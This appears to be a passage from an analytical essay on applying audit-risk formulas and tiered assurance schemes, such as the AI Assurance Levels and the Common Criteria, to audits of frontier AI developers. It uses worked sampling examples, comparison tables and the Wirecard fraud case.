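| Inherent risk | Product of the three risks | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.3% |
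| 90% | 2.7% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 100% |

The last row looks absurd because it assumes an inherent risk of 100%, which means the auditor is certain that a material error arose. A clean result can then only mean that everyone missed it. Auditors often set inherent risk at the maximum to be cautious, which leads to larger samples when they plan the audit, but the figure makes no sense as a belief about the company once the audit is over.

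Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, adds that the conditional figure also depends on false alarms, the cases in which an auditor rejects a claim that is correct. Let *r* be the chance that the claim is materially wrong when it reaches the auditor, which is inherent risk times control risk. Let *a* be the chance of a false alarm. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

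> risk after a clean result = (r × DR) ÷ (r × DR + (1 − r) × (1 − a))

With no false alarms and an inherent risk of 75%, this formula gives 2.8%, where Leslie's gives 8.3%. The answers differ because Leslie assumes that the auditor has looked at what the company's controls caught and found no material error there, while this formula allows a third way to end up with a clean result, in which the controls corrected an error before the auditor arrived. Both calculations are correct under their own assumptions, so an auditor has to decide which one fits the engagement. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches*, a thesis on the history of these methods, lists an ill-defined event structure among the main criticisms of the formula, and the gap between these two results is a good example.

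Leslie also objects that the simple formulas allow only two possibilities, no error or an error exactly at the threshold, when real error rates can be anywhere. In one deliberately extreme calculation, the true rate is equally likely to be just above or just below a 3% threshold. After a clean sample of 115 items, the chance that it is above the threshold is still almost 50%, because two rates that close produce clean samples almost equally often.

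The formula's defenders reply that it is only a planning tool. The PCAOB appendix describes it as "not intended to be a mathematical formula" that covers every factor, and IFAC treats risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement that cannot be measured precisely. Leslie answers that auditors should plan with the same model they use to evaluate the evidence. Otherwise they may finish the planned work, find nothing, and assume they have met their risk target when the real risk is several times higher.

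Another defence is that setting inherent risk at 100% makes the calculated risk higher than the real risk in ordinary cases. Leslie's figures support this when the initial probability of an error is 50% or less. Above 50%, the real risk is higher than the calculated risk, and quickly becomes much higher. Leslie concedes that probably well under half of audits fall in this range, but doubts that this would comfort people who lost money in one of them.

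I find the defence fairly convincing for routine company accounts, where material errors are uncommon and auditors have seen many similar clients. Leslie's own calculations show that the choice of method matters little when the auditor has no strong prior view. After a clean sample of 100 items, the ordinary calculation gives a 4.8% risk that the error rate is 3% or more, and the Bayesian one gives 4.7%. The profession never settled on one approach. In *Audit Risk Modelling*, Woodhead (1992) describes a multiplicative planning formula in the United States and Britain and a Bayesian one in Canada, and tries to combine them. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its standards on evidence, risk response and analytical procedures, meant to embed the risk-based approach further.

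### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

The formula also leaves out non-sampling risk, the risk that the auditor errs for reasons unrelated to sample size. The auditor may choose an unsuitable test or miss a fault in a document. The PCAOB appendix assumes that good supervision makes this risk negligible, although the same standard says that an auditor can test every item and still miss a material error.

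Auditors can offset some of these mistakes by doing more work. If the auditor of the safeguard log recognises only 80% of the faulty entries, a sample of 59 gives a detection risk of 9% instead of 5%. Raising the sample to 74 brings the risk back to 5%.

A flaw that affects every item is different. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the test cannot reveal the error at all, for example because the timestamps come from a clock that somebody set wrongly. Then:

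> detection risk = q + (1 − q) × (1 − p)^n

If *q* is 10%, a sample of 59 gives a detection risk of about 14%, and no sample, however large, can bring it below 10%. To get below that, the auditor would need a different kind of evidence, such as timestamps from another company's servers. IFAC guidance likewise states that gathering more evidence may not make up for its poor quality.

### Applying the formula to AI companies

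No published audit of a frontier AI company appears to use the formula, though a little-known one may. The closest parallel is probably in the EU's rules for audits of large online platforms. They define the same three risks and, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), make reducing detection risk the purpose of sampling.

The safeguard log was a favourable example because it had 200,000 similar entries. Releases are much scarcer. The developer in the running example deployed forty models in a year, many of them variants. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, or three or four a year.

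With so few items, the usual sample sizes no longer apply. If one release that skipped the procedure would be material, the auditor must inspect 38 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If two releases would have to skip it to be material, the auditor must inspect 31 to have the same chance of finding at least one. Inspecting all 40 is simpler and removes sampling risk. The records could still be wrong, or the auditor could misread them, and the sampling formula doesn't account for either risk. Pooling several years would give more releases, but the company may have rewritten its procedure in the meantime.

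Control risk is difficult to set below 100% because the controls are so new. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers AI companies' organisational controls or their compliance with their safety frameworks. Model risk management, an older discipline for controlling the risks of relying on models, has a similar gap. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the 2026 revision of the discipline's guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An auditor who cannot rely on the controls can still do the audit, but only through direct tests.

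Control risk may become usable, and I expect that to happen for claims about procedures well before it happens for claims about what a model can do. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about governance, such as who has authority to stop a release, to stay valid for longer than assurance about a model's behaviour, which becomes outdated as people find new ways around safeguards. An auditor could test a release gate over several years and build up reason to trust it.

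Inherent risk is the hardest of the three to put a number on. An auditor of company accounts can draw on experience of how often similar clients make material errors. There is very little such experience for a claim that a release will not contribute to a catastrophe, and a clean record is weak evidence. If a hundred frontier releases had passed without a catastrophe, that would rule out only a risk above roughly 3% per release, at 95% confidence, even if every release carried the same independent risk. The risk is unlikely to be the same, because newer models are more capable than the ones in the record.

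The missing figure matters because the conditional risk depends heavily on it. In an audit with a detection risk of 5% and no reliance on controls, a claim that had a 1% chance of being wrong beforehand has about a 0.05% chance of being wrong after a clean result. If the chance beforehand was 50%, the chance afterward is about 5%, and if it was 90%, about 31%. Two readers who accept every detail of the audit could therefore still disagree about how likely the claim is to be wrong if they started with different views of the company.

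Model evaluations also have errors that repetition does not reduce. Suppose a testing team asks a model 500 questions about making a pathogen and runs the whole set twenty times. The repetition reduces the effect of random variation in the answers, but it does not correct for weak elicitation, where the testers' methods fail to bring out abilities that a more skilled team could have found. Concealment by the company raises detection risk in much the same way, because more samples of doctored evidence would not expose the deception.

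Tests of safeguards have a related weakness. An auditor who draws 299 prompts at random from a fixed collection of attacks, and sees the filter block every one, has good evidence that it blocks at least 99% of that collection. But real attackers change their prompts when they fail, so the 99% figure may be a poor guide to what a determined person could achieve in a week.

### Claims that admit a number

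An auditor can attach a number to an AI claim mainly when there are many similar items to sample and a reliable way to recognise an error in each one.

| Claim | What the auditor can quantify | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read flagged conversations within a day | An upper limit on the error rate in the log | Whether the log is complete and which error rate is tolerable |
| Every model went through the release procedure | The number of lapses found, if the auditor inspects every release | Whether the records are genuine and how serious each lapse is |
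| The filter blocks at least 99% of attacks | An upper limit on failures in a defined collection of prompts | Whether real attacks resemble the collection |
| The model cannot give novices meaningful help with a pathogen | Random variation in the test scores | Whether the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and what counts as meaningful help |
| The remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptably low | Nothing, with this method | The whole argument, including how much risk is acceptable |

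Even when an auditor can report a number, the wording has to match what the auditor calculated. For the safeguard log, an auditor could accurately write: "We inspected 299 randomly chosen entries and found no errors. If 1% or more of the entries had been wrong, a sample like this would have come out clean at most 5% of the time." The auditor could not support the statement "We are 95% certain that the company's claim is true" without also estimating how likely the claim was to be true before the audit.

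## The tiered schemes proposed for frontier AI audits

Accountants have two levels of assurance and leave any gradations between them to the auditor's judgement. Frontier AI researchers have proposed finer gradings. The most detailed are the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), the paper came out alongside the launch of AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote such audits. AVERI plans some pilot audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage describes it as a think tank that isn't trying to be the auditor. Several of his co-authors do work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

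### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AAL rates the audit, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The paper defines the grade in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. In the glossary, it describes how confident a sceptical third party can be, given the auditor's access, evidence and methods. These can differ, because an auditor who has worked with a developer's staff for months may trust them completely, while a foreign government reading the report has no reason to. The glossary's definition is more useful, because readers can check an auditor's access and methods but not the auditor's state of mind.

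Much of the difference between levels is in how much access the auditor gets. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of what happens inside the model. White-box access gives the auditor access to everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
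|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing power | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | The same, with records that resist tampering |
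| Access to the organisation | Signed statements, organisation chart, some documents on the system | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Full access for several audit teams, with inspections at short notice |
| Main methods | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attempts to break safeguards, interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's own evaluations, extensive attacks on safeguards, comparing practice with policy | Automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Separate verification by independent teams, attacks on the verification tools themselves |
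| Who audits | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations under a lead auditor | Several accredited auditors, whom the company does not pay | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

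Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. They give a single estimate for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which is probably too low for AAL-4 because that level adds further audit teams, site inspections and hardware testing to everything in AAL-3.

The next table shows what each level can support.

| Level | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Example conclusion, in short |
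|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined, selective reporting of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that this deployment went through the release gate |
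| AAL-3 | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties or tampering with the monitoring | The auditor sees all major training runs, and no undisclosed run exceeded the agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits on further training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

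### What changes at each step

Take the developer from earlier sections, which claims that it followed its release procedure for all forty models it deployed this year.

An AAL-1 auditor would probably examine one of the forty models. The auditor could run tests on that model, read an overview of its safeguards and interview the people in charge of releases. If the company stated that its testers had measured dangerous capabilities before the executive signed, the auditor would mostly accept the statement. The findings go out of date quickly.

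At AAL-2, the auditor still uses the company's documents to decide where to look, but bases the conclusion mainly on direct evidence. The auditor would rerun some of the tests, read the release checklist and the records of any disputes, and ask staff in different departments how releases really work. The auditor also checks that the model it examines is the one customers use, and verifies most or all of the safety case. After months of this work, the auditor could confirm that the model went through the procedure. It could confirm the same for the other thirty-nine models only if it had sampled them, and it would probably miss a forty-first that the company had never mentioned.

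At AAL-3 the whole company is in scope by default. The auditor would follow releases as they happened, so its conclusions could cover all forty. Records of how the company used its computing power would make it hard to hide a large training run. The audit's conclusions would still depend on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. According to Brundage and colleagues, someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

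AAL-4 is meant to provide "very high assurance", a term with no settled meaning in auditing. Brundage and colleagues therefore borrow from arms control, where inspectors must satisfy governments that expect each other to cheat. One use they have in mind is checking an agreement between the United States and China on minimum AI safety standards.

The readiness forecasts for the upper levels depend on new verification technology, but the levels also require institutions that did not exist when the paper appeared. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, and AAL-3 requires an oversight body that reads unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. The paper recommends creating both an accreditation programme and an oversight body. Its stated conditions for AAL-2 readiness are standard methods and ways to protect the company's intellectual property. A team could have met both conditions by mid-2026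 and still not have qualified, because nobody could have accredited it.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing the wrong conclusion by treating a part or a simplified picture as enough to judge the whole. One form is the portfolio blindness described earlier, in which the auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. The paper describes three other forms.

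- **Configuration drift.** A company can change the system around a model without touching the model itself, so results from a test version may not hold for the version that customers use.
- **Safe components in an unsafe assembly.** A model may refuse harmful requests in an ordinary chat but do harmful things as part of an agent that chains together many actions. The error can also run the other way, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.
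- **Mismatched security boundaries.** A company may protect its public service well and store its model weights carelessly. An auditor who looks only at the service will then underestimate the risk of theft.

Each AAL should rule out more of these errors than the one below. An AAL-1 auditor can avoid mistaking a model for the larger system around it, but can rule out few other errors. An AAL-2 auditor also looks at more of the surrounding safeguards and checks that the tested model matches the deployed one, which rules out some configuration drift. At AAL-3 the remaining errors are few and well defined, and at AAL-4 auditors closely monitor any that are still likely.

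This explains why an auditor at a higher level examines more of the company as well as looking harder. An auditor can also avoid an abstraction error by claiming less. For example, an auditor who saw only one deployment can accurately conclude that it went through the release gate. But a customer who reads that the developer "has had an AAL-2 audit" may then make the error by assuming that the whole company passed. Reporting a company's AAL without the audit's conclusion would invite this error, which the levels exist to prevent.

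Even with wider access, an auditor also needs a way to combine the findings into a judgement about the company. For example, an auditor might find strong safeguards on the products, weak protection of the weights and a conscientious safety team. Brundage and colleagues call for research on a standard way to combine such findings, perhaps an "organizational safety and security case", and describe the AALs as an early step towards one.

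### The recommended levels, and whether AAL-1 is an audit

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that the more advanced group might include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They leave open when AAL-3 or AAL-4 should apply. In general, they consider a lower level appropriate when a mistaken audit would do less harm, and a higher one when companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

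The lowest level, AAL-1, provides limited assurance. The paper acknowledges that AAL-1 engagements "are not enough to qualify as audits" under some standards in other fields, but includes them because they still provide better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. AAL-1 also does not fit well with the paper's definition of frontier AI auditing, which requires "deep, secure access to non-public information", because an AAL-1 auditor gets only a limited amount of such information, about one system.

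Homewood and colleagues would probably call AAL-1 a review, the word they chose for their own proposal because audits tend to be more formal and usually give more assurance. The choice matters because many readers will see the word "audit" without the number. However, AAL-1 was the best that existed in AI in January 2026, so a scale that started above it would have given companies no first step. Calling the lowest level an assessment would have kept that step without giving it the reputation of a financial audit.

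AAL-1 might not always count as limited assurance under the accountants' rules, which allow an auditor to do little testing but require suitable criteria. In the paper's example conclusion, the auditor finds no evidence that the system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Two evaluators could disagree about what counts as reliable or novel, so the auditor would have to define both words before an accountant could sign the conclusion.

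### What "moderate" means

According to the paper's glossary, reasonable assurance corresponds to AAL-2, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 go beyond it. The label for AAL-2, "moderate", is confusing for anyone who knows accounting terms, because accountants used to use that word for the lower of their two assurance levels.

Around 2000, the international standard on assurance engagements had "high" and "moderate" levels of assurance, with moderate as the level for reviews. The IAASB replaced these terms with "reasonable" and "limited" when it issued ISAE 3000 in 2003. American attestation standards kept describing reviews as moderate assurance for more than a decade afterward. AA1000AS, a sustainability assurance standard, still uses "high" and "moderate".

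| Accountants' term now | Accountants' earlier term | Corresponding AAL and its label |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Moderate | AAL-1, "limited" |
| Reasonable | High | AAL-2, "moderate" |
| None | None | AAL-3, "high" |
| None | None | AAL-4, "very high" |

An accountant could therefore underrate an AAL-2 report by taking "moderate" to mean a review, or take AAL-3 to be ordinary reasonable assurance, which accountants still describe as a high level. "Moderate" also suggests a fixed midpoint on a scale, which never suited reviews because they vary so widely. The abbreviation is also used in American government guidance on logging in to computer systems, where "AAL2" is an Authenticator Assurance Level that requires two proofs of identity. Brundage and colleagues say the overlap was unintentional.

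Whatever its label, AAL-2 arguably amounts to reasonable assurance on a single release. The auditor repeats tests, inspects records and does not rely on what managers say, much as in the reasonable-assurance plan for the release claim set out earlier. In accounting, however, the claim fixes the scope and the level describes how well the auditor tested that claim, so an accountant can give reasonable assurance on one release or on all forty. In the AAL scheme, scope grows with the level. An auditor who wanted to give reasonable assurance on the whole year's releases would need to look across the company, which is closer to AAL-3.

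AAL-2 is somewhat weaker on fraud than the reasonable assurance that investors are used to. An auditor of company accounts must plan to detect material misstatements whether they come from mistakes or fraud, although fraud is harder to find, whereas an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them.

### Separate choices for compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues proposed a different kind of grading in 2025, for reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. They set out six questions a company must answer when it commissions a review, with three options for each.

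| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm with several kinds of specialist |
| What can they see? | Structural information | Structural and procedural information, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical information |
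| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key parties | A public summary, with private details for key parties |
| What happens after a failure? | No delays | Delays to some activities until a few key areas comply | Delays to some activities until more key areas comply |
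| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company can choose "comprehensive" for one question and "minimalist" for another. For example, it may be unconcerned about cost but reluctant to let outsiders see its technical systems.

The choice of information has the most direct effect on assurance. Structural information, such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements, shows how a company intends to govern itself. With only this, a reviewer of the release claim could confirm that a procedure exists and that somebody is responsible for it. Procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails, would show whether the steps left records. Operational information comes from watching and talking to the people who do the work, and might reveal that engineers routinely ask for signatures after launch. Technical information, such as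 system logs, would let the reviewer check the order of events directly.

A minimalist review gives less assurance than AAL-1, at least about how a model behaves, because the reviewer never tests a model. Homewood and colleagues say that structural information supports only limited assurance of actual compliance. The company may also announce only that a review took place, so outsiders might not learn whether the company passed.

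The six choices partly depend on one another. If reviewers see only structural information, there is little point in hiring an evaluation firm, and they lack the evidence to check a list of detailed controls. Some of the choices also don't make the findings more reliable. Delaying a launch after a failed review gives the company a reason to comply, and publishing more lets outsiders use the findings. An overall grade that averaged the six would mix the quality of the evidence with the company's response to it.

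### The Common Criteria and their seven levels

IT security has used a numbered scale of this kind for decades. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. They define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7.

| Level | Official description |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested |
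| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested |

At EAL1, an evaluator tests the product against a description of what it should do. By EAL4 the evaluator also examines the design and source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply mathematical proofs about the design. According to the standard, the effort increases in scope (how much of the product the evaluator covers), depth (how detailed the design information is) and rigour (how formal the method is). The evaluator also tries to break the product, assuming a stronger attacker at the higher levels. This attacker is an outsider, whereas the opponent at AAL-4 is the audited company itself.

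The levels measure how thoroughly an evaluator checked a product against security claims, which the vendor usually writes, rather than how secure the product is. For example, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements it met assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users and only inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. Those assumptions fit the internet poorly, and Microsoft went on issuing patches for serious flaws. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued at the time that the certificate gave a lot of information about Microsoft's paperwork and very little about the quality of the software. The evaluators had not necessarily made a mistake, but buyers had taken the grade as a measure of the product itself.

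The EAL number also proved a poor basis for comparison, because two firewalls could both hold EAL4 certificates after meeting different requirements. The American scheme later stopped evaluating products against the general levels and now uses "protection profiles", which set the security requirements for one type of product and the tests an evaluator must perform. In 2014 the countries that accept one another's certificates lowered the highest level they would generally recognise from EAL4 to EAL2, except for products evaluated against profiles they had agreed on.

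The same could happen with AALs. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, just as a vendor writes its own security claims, so two developers could each earn AAL-2 for following very different rules. Brundage and colleagues partly guard against this by asking auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry practice as well as their own policies. But they say that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for frontier AI. Until such criteria exist, readers can compare AAL-2 reports by how hard the auditors looked but not by what the companies had to achieve.

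### What a single number combines

An AAL combines the scope of an audit, its length, the auditor's access and the reader's confidence in the result. These often rise together, because a longer audit with more access usually covers more and supports firmer conclusions. The table gives three audits of the example developer in which they don't rise together.

| Audit | Points towards a low level | Points towards a high level |
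|---|---|---|
| An auditor spends two weeks matching signatures to access times for all forty releases, using an outside company's server records | Two weeks, one narrow question | Direct evidence on every release |
| An auditor spends eight months interviewing staff and reading policies in every department, but sees no test logs | Heavy reliance on what the company says | Eight months, the whole company |
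| An auditor gets white-box access to one model for three weeks | Three weeks, one model | Access typical of AAL-3 |

The first auditor would be almost certain of the answer to a narrow question, while the second would have only weak support for an answer to a much broader one. The level descriptions include no rule for assigning a level to either audit.

For the same effort, an audit that covers more products gives less certainty about each one. Suppose the developer has five products, each with its own log of safety reviews, and the auditor has time to inspect 300 entries. If the auditor takes them all from one log and finds no errors, the sample rules out an error rate of 1% or more in that log, at the 95% level used earlier. If the auditor takes 60 from each log and finds no errors, the samples rule out only a rate of 5% or more in each. Pooling the 300 entries doesn't help, because an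 overall rate of just under 1% could still mean a rate of nearly 5% in one product and none in the others. Which audit is better depends on whether the reader uses one of the products or all of them.

The boundaries between the levels are also blurred. A three-month engagement could be AAL-1 or AAL-2 by duration. The paper gives AAL-1 auditors "black-box" access that includes the model's written reasoning and its raw output scores, but the glossary lists both as examples of gray-box access, which belongs to AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and say that policy research on the design of an oversight body should specify them more rigorously. Later work could therefore fix these problems, but combining several measures in one number is part of the design.

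### One ladder or several scales

The strongest reason to keep one ladder is that busy people can use it. An insurer or a procurement officer can write "AAL-2 or above" into a contract without knowing what gray-box access is. Lawmakers could require a higher level as a developer's models become more capable. A single ladder also gives researchers a target, as in the paper's call for pilots of AAL-3 and then AAL-4.

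A single ladder of levels also makes it harder for companies to choose the most flattering measure. With four separate scales, a developer could advertise that its auditor had the highest grade of access and mention further down that the auditor examined one small model. Accounting has kept to two levels, and outsiders have difficulty telling even those apart. A report with four grades would probably confuse more readers than it helped.

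The case for separate scales is that readers need different things. A hospital that uses one product wants a firm answer about that product, while a government worried about secret training runs needs wide scope and is less interested in any particular release. Neither can tell from a single number which audit suits it. A single number also gives companies less reason to allow deeper audits, because a developer that pays for a deep examination of its most dangerous model may get the same grade as one that pays for routine tests.

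The paper's own proposals keep some of the measures separate, so that an audit report would state its scope and its assurance level in different sections. For government purchasing, Brundage and colleagues suggest that agencies could specify a level of assurance, a scope of risks and the auditor's accreditation as three separate conditions. Homewood and colleagues mention an even finer approach, in which the reviewer grades their confidence in each commitment of a safety framework, from "not at all confident" to "fully confident". They note that reviewers don't commonly do this. The approach resembles the accountants' practice, described earlier, of giving reasonable assurance on one part of a claim and limited assurance on another.

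The Common Criteria have a partial solution that AI auditors could copy. A certificate can show a level with a plus sign, such as EAL4+, when the evaluator met every requirement of that level and some from higher levels, which the certificate's documents list. An AI auditor could set the level by the weakest measure, so that nobody could reach AAL-2 through access or duration alone, and then list whatever exceeded that level. The two-week audit of signatures would be AAL-1+, with a note that the auditor checked every release against outside records. The eight-month series of interviews would be plain AAL-1, despite its length. This would underrate some good audits, but a reader who saw only the number would be less likely to trust an audit too much.

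## Levels that assume the company may hide evidence

Brundage and colleagues largely assume an honest company at the two lower AALs and leave deliberate deception to AAL-3 and AAL-4. Accountants have long made a similar distinction between error and fraud, and their record gives some idea of how well an ordinary audit works against someone trying to defeat it.

### Error and fraud

IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind a false figure was intentional. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. PCAOB's *AS 2401* makes the same distinction for American listed companies. Both standards leave it to the courts to decide whether a crime took place.

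Suppose a developer claims that it followed its release procedure for all forty models. The claim could be false because an engineer forgot to test one model, which is error, or because a manager had the test log backdated, which is fraud. The engineer's mistake leaves traces, such as a gap in the dates or a colleague who mentions it when asked, but whoever backdated the log was trying to remove those traces. This is why AS 2401 warns that procedures that detect errors may not detect fraud.

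Intent also affects materiality. Under ISA 240, even a small fraud by senior managers is ordinarily material, because it raises doubts about the people responsible for the company's controls. One release form that an executive knowingly backdated could therefore matter more than five that were late through carelessness.

Fraud is harder for an auditor to find than error, and according to ISA 240, fraud by managers is harder still, because managers can alter records and override controls. The auditor's main protection is professional scepticism. The PCAOB asks auditors to stay alert to possible fraud whatever their past experience of the company, and to assume neither that its managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Under ISA 240, auditors must investigate inconsistent answers and any sign that a document may not be authentic. One example in the standard is an electronic file last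 edited after its supposed completion date.

Without such a warning sign, auditors need not perform procedures designed specifically to find forged documents, and AS 2401 adds that they rarely authenticate documents and aren't trained to do so. IAASB (2025) presented the new ISA 240 as a response to global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud. The revised standard clarifies what auditors must do but still doesn't require them to look for forgeries.

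Management representations give almost no protection against fraud. Managers must state in writing that they have told the auditor about any fraud they know of or suspect. Managers who have hidden a failed test will sign along with the honest ones, because a refusal would draw attention, so a signature hardly changes the probability that something is hidden. Representations are more useful against error, because managers may question their staff before signing. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on these statements and therefore has very little evidence against concealment.

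External auditors also detect few of the frauds that come to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. External auditors had examined the accounts of 83% of the victims but were the first to detect only about 2% of the frauds. Tips uncovered 43%, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The perpetrators tried to conceal the fraud in 89% of cases, most often by creating false documents.

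The 2% figure makes auditors look worse than they are. Only about 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, which are what financial auditors look for. Most of the rest were thefts or bribes, often too small to be material at a large company. The study omits undiscovered frauds. A developer that hid a failed safety test would probably resemble the cases that are harder to detect, because senior people would be involved. ACFE found that frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary staff.

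### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. It became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half its revenue and most of its profits did not exist. The accounting firm EY had given it clean audit opinions for nearly a decade (*German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent*, The Irish Times, 2024). These were ordinary audits of company accounts, so each opinion gave reasonable assurance.

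Wirecard booked the invented revenue mainly through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for it. Wirecard said a trustee held the proceeds in bank accounts. In September 2026, the presiding judge in the criminal trial said the court had found no indication that this business existed (*Wirecard-Prozess*, finanzen.at, 2026). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says the business was real and others diverted the profits. *Wirecard-Skandal*, by the German news agency dpa-AFX, reports that nobody at the trial disputes that the fraud took place, only who committed it.

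The forged evidence reached EY from what looked like an independent source. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager and the main prosecution witness, told the judges that he forged bank statements and balance confirmations in the name of the Singapore trustee, Citadelle. According to The Irish Times (2023), he said the documents then went to Citadelle, which sent them to EY. An auditor who checked only that the confirmations came from the trustee would have missed the forgery.

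The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* reports that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee instead of checking directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. Wirecard later said that the money had moved to the Philippines. In June 2020 two banks there denied that Wirecard was a client, Fortune (2020) reported, and EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. An earlier fraud, at the Italian dairy group Parmalat, also involved a confirmation request that never reached the bank, according to Fortune (2020).

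EY said that even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover this kind of fraud, according to City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’*. Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports that an EY auditor said relying on the trustees' information complied with auditing rules. But the German parliament's special investigator, Martin Wambach, found that EY had missed signs of fraud and had accepted executives' verbal assurances on key questions. The German audit watchdog fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients in Germany. EY dropped its appeal but said it disagreed with some of the findings.

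The critics are more convincing about these particular audits, because asking a bank to confirm a balance is routine. But if EY's auditor was right about the rules, an auditor could have followed them and still accepted the forgeries, so reasonable assurance might not expose a deceptive company.

Wambach's findings on the 2018 audit also show why EY could not have solved the problem by collecting more confirmations from the same people. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, he argued that Wirecard's data was not detailed enough to check individual transactions, and that EY appeared to have validated the revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partner firms and the trustee.

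### Why more testing does not help

Suppose a company has a material failure somewhere, and let *c* be the chance that it lies entirely outside what the auditor sees, because the company withheld the record, replaced it or never mentioned the system. The earlier formula for a test that cannot reveal an error then applies, with *c* in place of *q* and *d* for the ordinary detection risk, which depends on the sample size:

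> detection risk with concealment = c + (1 − c) × d

If *c* is 10% and *d* is 5%, the result is 14.5%, and no sample can bring it below 10%. The table uses the earlier sampling example, with a tolerable error rate of 5%.

| Chance that the failure is out of view (c) | 59 records (d = 5%) | 90 records (d = 1%) | Unlimited testing (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 5% |
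| 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50% |

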